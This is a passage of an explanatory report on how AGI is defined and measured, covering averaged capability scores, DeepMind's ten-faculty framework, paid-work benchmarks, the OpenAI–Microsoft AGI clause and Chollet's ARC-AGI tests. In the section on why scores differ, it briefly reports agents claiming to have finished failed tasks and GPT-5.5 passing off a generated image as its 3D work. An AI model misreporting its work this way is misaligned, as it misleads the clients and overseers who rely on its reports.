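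GPT-5's score of 57% is measured against a maximum that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. They gave no scores for people, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5 had 57% of a typical graduate's ability. Their sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would miss both. The score also depends on the grader's judgement, because the definition specifies tasks but the grader must find suitable tests for them. Another grader could reasonably arrive at a somewhat different total.

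The scores are also out of date. The project website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still took its figures from the original paper. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but apparently nobody has rescored the leading models to check.

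### Can an average hide a missing ability?

Adding up ten scores lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its zero for memory storage, although skill in mathematics doesn't help a system remember earlier events. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest can limit the whole system.

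The geometric mean captures this idea. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the mean zero, however high the other nine scores are. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero by this measure.

Fourati's own measure uses a whole family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, then the average with exponent p is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

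When p = 1, M(p) is the plain average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches 0, M(p) approaches the geometric mean. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
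| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's plain average for GPT-5 is a point above the published total. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than zero because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. That number is arbitrary, and using one thousandth instead would roughly double the geometric mean. The final score of 24% depends less on this choice and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

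To support the lower figure, Fourati notes that it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning, and a low score is little indication of whether a model's abilities are balanced. Percentages on two different scales can also be close by coincidence.

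Someone who prefers the plain average can reasonably object that the strict averages depend too heavily on the lowest scores. Suppose that GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to 30% of full marks while everything else stayed the same. The plain average would rise from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. With the memory storage score still at zero, the geometric mean hides nearly all of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fourati accepts that the strictest averages are "excessively punitive" and therefore proposes a measure that blends them with gentler ones.

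Strict averages also depend heavily on how abilities are divided. McGrew's list of sixteen treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have had nine scores, none of them zero. Its plain average would have risen only slightly, to 61%, but its geometric mean would have been 54% instead of about 15%.

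In practice, a strength can also sometimes make up for a weakness. Developers compensate for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a lot of text at once, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because supplying so much text takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Their warning is fair for long projects, but a lack of long-term memory may not matter for a question that a model can answer in one sitting.

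So the right average depends on the task. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that their total could mislead, because a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. (By Fourati's method, the same system would score about 38% if its other nine scores were perfect.) They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. The choice of average doesn't affect what counts as AGI under their definition, because a system with full marks in everything scores 100% by every one of these averages. It only affects how far from AGI a weaker system appears to be.

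### Uneven profiles

Researchers often call a pattern of very high and very low abilities "jagged". People's abilities are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's pattern departs from the usual human one. The result for each task is the model's score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of human scores, which measures their spread. Results are capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme ability cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks.

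Results from two Google models on two tests illustrate the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME, a mathematics competition on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which put it 1.02 standard deviations below. Its index was 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both tests, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and its lower index of 0.91 means that its performance was more even.

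Two tasks are too few to describe a model, and the example again raises the problem of which humans to compare it with. The AIME baseline comes from a select group, whom Morris, Altman and colleagues call experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 baseline is closer to a general sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have looked even more uneven if it had been compared with ordinary adults on both. The index also ignores how good a system is, so one that is equally bad at everything gets a perfect score of zero. Morris, Altman and colleagues therefore propose tracking the index together with a system's floor, the level it reaches across all its abilities, and they identify progress towards AGI with a rising floor. They note that a system could be at human level on average without being at all like a human.

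Current models remain uneven. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 very easy questions about text and images, such as how many blocks are on a table. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout, to test whether a model gets such things right every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, managed this 92.4% of the time (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Most benchmarks are designed to find the hardest problems a model can solve, so they are unlikely to reveal failures of this kind (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

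### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind has also proposed a way to compare a model's full range of cognitive abilities with those of real people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that earlier tests cover too little of human cognition and lack good human comparisons. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

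The list overlaps with the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but it has separate entries for learning, attention and metacognition. Speed has no separate entry because it depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it. The list also brings back control of a body or a robot's moving parts, as part of generation. It mentions touch and smell only briefly, because nobody knows how much they matter for intelligence.

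Testing would go in three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school.
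3. Testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

This baseline is lower than one based on skilled specialists and probably closer to what most people mean by "human level". A system above the 50th percentile on all ten faculties would still be unlike the median person. It would outperform half the sample on each faculty, but a different half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but it is surely well below half.

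Burnell and colleagues published hypothetical profiles and measured no real model. They thought existing tests were too patchy to do so, especially in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly announced the framework in March 2026 in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. The competition produced *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which includes a task where a model chooses, before each question, whether to answer outright for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. The model does best if it can tell how likely it is to be right. The rest of the battery has 452 items covering the same five faculties.

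Others have used the framework only in part. *Gubernaut* (2026), which describes software for regulating an AI agent's behaviour, sorts the software's effects by the ten faculties but counts only two as measured. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a profile of a real model that covers all ten faculties and uses the representative human sample the framework requires.

### Do human tests work on machines?

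The same test result can indicate different things about a person and a machine. An adult's inability to count the letters in "strawberry" would be a medical concern. Language models have struggled with this task because they receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so the mistake reflects how they take in words more than how they count. Correct answers can also mislead. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history test meant to measure memory, which instead measures the ability to search if the system can use the internet.

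This is partly a problem of tools, like the effect of the harness on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, and to give the human participants the same tools. They test the whole system because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model counts as more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

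Even if a person and a machine take a test with the same tools, it may not measure the same ability in both. A test that measures the same ability in different groups has what psychologists call measurement invariance, and they have to establish this even when all the groups are people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues on this point, arguing that decades of research on how a test works in people cannot show what it measures in a machine. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues had already said that researchers should check whether human tests suit computers before using the tests as benchmarks.

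Even if models that do well on one test also do well on others, as people do, the tests may not measure the same abilities in models as in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many of the models' capabilities rise with the amount of computing power used to train them. If larger models are simply better at most things, their scores on different tests will be correlated whatever abilities the tests measure.

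It is more useful to check whether a test score predicts what a model does outside the test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a case in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and then by their behaviour on related tasks. The rankings did not match, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Tests of reasoning or memory may predict behaviour better than these tests of attitudes, but that needs separate evidence. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how a weakness in any of the ten faculties affects a system's practical work, and they want systems tested on that work before anyone deploys them.

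## Work and everyday tasks as the test

Some companies and researchers define AGI by the work a system can do, because an employer can't tell from a profile of ten faculties whether the system can do the payroll. This definition also avoids the worry that a memory test may measure different things in a person and a machine, since a correct payroll is useful however the system produced it. But someone has to decide which work counts and how well a system must do it.

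### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and each part of that definition is open to interpretation. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in a copy from March 2019 and in the current version.

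"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to direct every step, but the charter does not specify how long a system must work alone or how often it may ask for help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition without the autonomy condition. It counts a system as AGI if the system can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains, so one that checked with a person every hour could qualify.

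"Outperform humans" could mean doing better work than the typical worker or the best one, and it could also mean working faster or more cheaply. A translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional but costs a thousandth as much outperforms the professional only in some of these senses.

"Most economically valuable work" is the vaguest part of the definition. Counting tasks, hours or wages gives different answers. The phrase seems to include physical work such as building and nursing, which many discussions of AGI leave out. It is also unclear whether unpaid work counts. Cooking dinner is economically valuable in a restaurant, and presumably at home too.

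### Jobs, coffee and a list of ten tasks

Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005, in the article where he also argued for a single educable system. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Doing a job acceptably is a lower bar than the charter's "outperform". Nobody appears to have measured this fraction. Existing benchmarks sample tasks from many occupations, but a job also involves deciding which tasks need doing and dealing with the people who want them done.

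The coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires much less skill. A robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which means finding the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and working out how to use the machine. Most adults could do this. Robots have made coffee in settings their developers prepared, but as of December 2026 no one seems to have published a trial across ordinary homes unfamiliar to the robot.

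At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about language models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, with a list of ten tasks as its terms. According to the AGI Society, they count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the list when he responded to the claims made at GPT-6 Astra's launch. The results below come from the AGI Society's comparison and OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

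| Task | Nearest evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | No standard test |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | Astra almost always finds particular passages in texts longer than a novel, which doesn't show that it understands them |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Astra scored 4.2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination test, where lower is better; its predecessor scored 12.2% |
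| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Nearly perfect on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and simple |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Harvey, a legal software firm, praises Astra's work, but praise is not an error count |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Not shown; Astra completed 57.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult computer work |
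| Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No standard test |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | No standard test |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | OpenAI put forward a proof by an internal model for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

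The case is strongest for the video games and the last two tasks, if a mathematical discovery counts as a scientific one. That is well short of eight, although nobody has run a suitable test for several of the others. The list is also much harder than "human level" suggests. Three of the ten tasks require work of prize-winning quality, and a system may miss only two, so it has to manage at least one of those three, which hardly any person could do.

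### Measures of paid work

Four recent benchmarks use tasks much closer to what people are paid to do.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Comparison with people | Newest top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 84.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Evaluators compare the result with the paid freelancer's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
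| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 public tasks in 55 fields | None; software checks the result against a hidden reference | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| AutomationBench | More than 600 office tasks in simulated companies | None; software checks the final records and messages | 43% to 68%, depending on the department |

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark around the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals wrote the tasks, and completing one took a professional seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer from a spreadsheet of prices. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the occupation compares the model's result with a professional's without knowing which is which, then picks the better one or calls a tie. By February 2026 the best model won or tied 74% of the time, and OpenAI's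 *Introducing GPT‑5.5* later reported 84.9%, apparently the newest official figure.

If the standard is "outperform", a tie doesn't meet it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, break down the 71% that GPT-5.2 achieved at its highest effort setting into 50% wins against the professionals and 21% ties. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, has since used GDPval's tasks to rank newer models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. That ranking compares the models only with one another, so it doesn't show how far ahead of or behind a person any of them is.

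On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), GPT-5.5 did as well as the human freelancer in only 6.3% of projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

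The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes to the testing. The testers improved the harness by adding a second agent that criticises the first one's work, and they gave Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models.

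Results on the RLI also depend heavily on whether one counts projects completed or money earned. Its projects cost an average of $632.60, but half of them cost $200 or less. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would earn less than a sixth of the total payment.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, worked with more than 250 industry experts to collect long tasks from non-physical industries, such as laying out a circuit board or finding genetic variants in a genome. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the current public version, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of tasks fully completed and an average score of 77.4% with partial credit. OpenAI announced 59.3% for Astra on an earlier version, which Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists as the partial-credit score; Astra fully completed 34.2% of those tasks. On the hardest tier, Sun and colleagues report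 that models fully complete less than 1% of tasks on average, though this averages over many combinations of model and harness, and the best ones presumably do better.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), from Zapier, which sells software for connecting office applications, tests whether agents can work across several applications while following company policy. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, someone asks the agent to mark a sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly the same name, a spreadsheet holds both an old and a new exchange rate, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email that the request doesn't mention. The agent must also notice that Meridian's parent account has an urgent support case. It passes only if it updates the right record, sends two correct emails and sends nothing to three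 teams that shouldn't be notified. The best scores in December 2026 range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

### Why the scores differ so much

The evidence that models fail at some tasks because they are long is weaker than it looks. RLI projects take people 29 hours on average, against seven for GDPval tasks, but models do no worse on the RLI's longer projects than on its shorter ones. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take experts about two hours each. Its top score in February 2026 was 30%, when GDPval's was 74%.

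Clear instructions probably matter more. A GDPval task comes with everything the worker needs and nothing else. APEX-Agents hides the useful files among unrelated ones, and in AutomationBench the agent has to discover some of the rules for itself. But RLI clients also supply complete instructions, so vague instructions can't explain why AI models do so badly there. Many RLI projects call for video, 3D models or music, which AI models handle less well than text. In the early tests, Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%.

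AI models are also poor at checking this kind of work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and a handsome picture of the finished room, which it had made with an image generator instead of from the 3D model. An AI agent that the Center for AI Safety tried as a judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In most of the failures Zapier analysed, the agent reported that it had finished the job.

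Scores fall further when a task counts only if every condition is met. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* scores the same kind of task by the share of objectives completed, and the best models complete 94%. If an agent met each of the six conditions in the Meridian example 94% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would meet all six only 0.94⁶ = 69% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an agent can get nearly every step right and still fail about a third of its tasks. Whether that is good enough depends on whether mistakes in the work can be fixed. A client can repair a bad paragraph in a report, but an email sent to the wrong customer can't be recalled.

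Actual jobs are less rigidly defined than the tasks in any of these benchmarks. A worker asks what the client really meant, gets feedback halfway through and remembers what went wrong last time, while the agents in GDPval and the RLI receive one set of instructions and deliver one result. The RLI also excludes projects that need direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI systems with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, and that people would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

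### Physical work

None of the four benchmarks includes manual labour. GDPval covers only occupations that people do mostly on computers, Agents' Last Exam covers only non-physical industries, and the RLI excludes projects that need physical work. A system could therefore get a perfect score on all of them and still be unable to do most of what a plumber or a nurse does. The AGI Society lists separate tests for robots and driverless cars, including Waymo's comparison of its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. Driving is paid work, but a system that can only drive is narrow, even if it drives very safely.

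### The OpenAI and Microsoft contract

For several years, a large amount of money depended on how OpenAI defined AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, but OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. In December 2024, as Willison recounts, the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

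A court could apply a profit threshold more easily than "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor measure of generality. A narrow system with no competitors might earn $100 billion, and a fully general one might earn little if ten rivals sold the same thing.

The next version, announced in October 2025, relied on the judgement of an independent expert panel, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so the declaration mattered less than before. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what definition the panel would use.

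The panel lost its purpose six months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. These dates and the cap are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. Willison takes the new terms to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

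### Hard cases

Suppose ten thousand programs, each trained for a single job, together did most paid work better than people. The charter uses the plural "systems", so the collection seems to qualify, although no program in it could do a job outside its training. An economist studying wages might not care about the difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted a machine that could learn any job, because engineers would have to build another program for each new kind of work. Real agents already combine systems in this way. In some early RLI tests, they had to use a separate video generator that had trouble writing legible text, so their videos had the same problem. The AGI Society raises a similar issue about Astra, since a different and more capable model produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

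A general system might also do no paid work. If the law reserved medicine and teaching for humans, a machine that could do both would still be just as capable. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues separate capability from deployment and base their definition on capability. The charter makes more sense if it is also read as being about capability.

Cost is harder to set aside, because whether work is economically valuable depends partly on what it costs to do. An agent that needed $2,000 worth of computing to do a $200 job could do the job, but nobody would use it. If computing became 95% cheaper, the same agent could do the job for $100 and would be worth using, but it would be odd to say that it had become more intelligent. The RLI avoids this problem by reporting cost savings separately from the share of projects that an agent can complete.

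The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines take them over. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Today's farm machinery and looms do a very large share of the work people did in 1800, yet nobody calls them AGI. They do a much smaller share of the work people value today, because their products became cheap and people moved on to other jobs. AI could have the same effect: if each task loses most of its price soon after a machine can do it, a system could take over one kind of work after another without ever doing "most" of what is valuable at the time.

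OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance work is already shifting, with demand for new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. That finding concerns one part of the market and doesn't show that freelancers as a whole have more work.

Fixing the list of tasks at some date would keep the test the same over time, but developers could then train their systems for those tasks. Agents' Last Exam tries to prevent this by keeping some tasks private and releasing a new public set about every six months. A more demanding test would give a system a job that did not exist when its developers trained it and measure how long the system takes to become useful.

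## Learning new skills

Some AGI researchers think intelligence is how well a system learns new skills. On their view, skills are products of intelligence, and a system can have many skills without being intelligent. An employer could measure how well a system learns by timing how long it takes to become useful at an unfamiliar job.

In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss (2002), who was building an AGI prototype, defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. He required learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. An autonomous learner picks up patterns from what it senses, without a teacher, and also explores and experiments. A goal-directed learner is selective, because the world contains far more detail than it could use. An adaptive learner fits new knowledge together with old and revises both when its goals or surroundings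 change. A robot taking the coffee test would meet all three requirements if it opened the cupboards unprompted, ignored the spice rack, and remembered how the new coffee machine worked without forgetting how the previous one did.

Voss criticised most AI of the time for learning in batches. Engineers trained a system once, on data they had selected and formatted, so some of the intelligence was theirs. He expected an AGI to gather knowledge for itself, and thought much of others' work on building large stores of knowledge would be wasted. Language models fit that prediction poorly, since developers made the broadest systems yet by batch training on an enormous store of text. But once training ends, these models learn little that lasts, which is the weakness that worried Voss. He offered no way to measure how well a system learns.

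### Chollet's definition

François Chollet proposed a measure of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers who know a task in advance can produce skill at it without making anything intelligent, either by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. Deep Blue's engineers relied largely on built-in knowledge, and AlphaZero's on practice games. Chollet therefore separates the system that learns from the program it produces. When a training procedure produces a network that plays a game, the network has the skill, but any intelligence belongs to the procedure.

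Chollet's definition has five parts. "The solution" in the table means the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and he measures its length the same way as Legg and Hutter's K.

| Ingredient | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Skill | The finished program's average score on the task |
| Scope | The tasks that count, each with a value that reflects how much it matters |
| Priors (P) | The share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning |
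| Experience (E) | The relevant new information the system receives while learning, as a multiple of the solution's length |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | The share of the solution still missing from the starting system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training, taken together |

A task has some generalisation difficulty if the simplest rule that works in training fails in the test. Suppose a program has to label points on a line as true or false, and learns in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true above zero", but in the test −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right. Legg and Hutter treat a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence, while Chollet warns that the shortest summary of the past may leave out information needed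 later.

The formula puts the ingredients together:

Intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of [value × skill × expected GD / (P + E)]

Chollet measures how much new skill a learner gains relative to what it started with and what it has experienced, counting only worthwhile tasks that it could not fully prepare for. The measure averages over the different courses of training the learner might go through, and courses that never bring it to the required skill contribute nothing.

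Suppose that two systems reach the same skill at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 10 million, and that a programmer gives a third system the whole strategy in advance. With invented numbers, the last part of the formula might come out like this:

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns from 50 games | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learns from 10 million games | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
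| Starts with the strategy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system that learned from 50 games, the one that learned from 10 million and the programmed one all play equally well. On Chollet's measure, however, the first is ten times as intelligent as the second, and the programmed system scores zero. The ratio is only ten, even though the second system played 200,000 times as many games, because the measure counts experience (E) in information rather than games. A game that only repeats what the system has already absorbed adds nothing to E, but a lesson that a slow learner needs many times counts each time. Playing ten million games would probably also lower generalization difficulty (GD), because fewer test positions would be new, and so widen the gap.

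Chollet thinks the scope should be human tasks. He agrees with LeCun that human minds are specialised, and compares them with human bodies, which evolved for the savanna and can also climb Everest but would be useless on Venus. Unlike LeCun, he still describes this limited breadth as general intelligence, which he treats as a matter of degree.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. Chollet himself offers his definition as a useful one, not as the "one true" definition. His measure gives no credit for accumulated knowledge. It rates two doctors who learn equally fast as equally intelligent, even if one has thirty more years of practice and most patients would choose that one. Someone who wants AGI for the work it can do therefore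 has reason to care about skill as well as learning.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it depends on the same uncomputable program lengths as universal intelligence. He created a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, as a practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To hold priors constant, he designed the puzzles to require only the ideas that some developmental psychologists think people are born with: objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. To limit experience, he gave every puzzle its own rule and only a handful of examples.

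The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and has twice replaced them with harder ones. The scores below come from its own reports, except the ARC-AGI-2 launch scores, which eWeek listed.

| Test | Task | Early scores | Later scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule for a coloured grid; takes people about 30 seconds | GPT-3, 0% (2020); GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | o3, 87.5% (December 2024) |
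| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same with several interacting rules; takes people about 5 minutes | 0% to 1.3% for several models | GPT-5.6, 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unexplained game | 0.1% to 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% (September 2026) |

For four years, making language models bigger hardly helped with ARC-AGI-1. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, at about $4,560 a puzzle. People did the puzzles for around $5 each. Chollet argued that earlier models could only retrieve patterns they had memorised, whereas o3 searched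 through possible chains of reasoning and so combined familiar pieces into something new. He called it a genuine breakthrough but said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 remained a difficult test for a little over a year. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best ordinary commercial model solved 37.6% of it at the end of 2025, and that a specialised system built on Gemini 3 Pro solved 54%. The report also described a sign that models had seen this kind of puzzle in training. The testers sent each grid as a table of digits without saying which colour each digit stood for, but Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours in its reasoning. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. This gives the model the experience that the test was supposed to limit, so a high score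 is weaker evidence of learning. ARC Prize believed that training on similar puzzles, whether accidental or deliberate, was helping models, but couldn't say how much.

The competition version is harder to pass because entries have to run offline. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, while the previous year's winner scored 24%.

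### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, 25 of which are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The games use no letters, numbers, familiar symbols or conventions such as green meaning "go". Early levels introduce the basic mechanics and later levels combine them, so a player who doesn't understand why the first level ended will soon get stuck.

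To check that people can learn the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for up to half an hour, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person could finish them all.

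The AI's score for each level is (h / a)², where h is the number of actions a person needed to finish the level and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The value of h is roughly the median among only the people who finished the level. A cap limits how much a lucky shortcut can raise the average, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a system that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

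In spring 2026, the best models did far worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and found three common failures. The models identified what an action did but not how it could help them win. They mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. They also sometimes finished a level without learning the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It never recovered from this mistake in the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing objects.

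Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% in early September, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November. Many capable models remain far behind, including Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. The best offline entry in the 2026 competition scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

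### What the two harnesses measure

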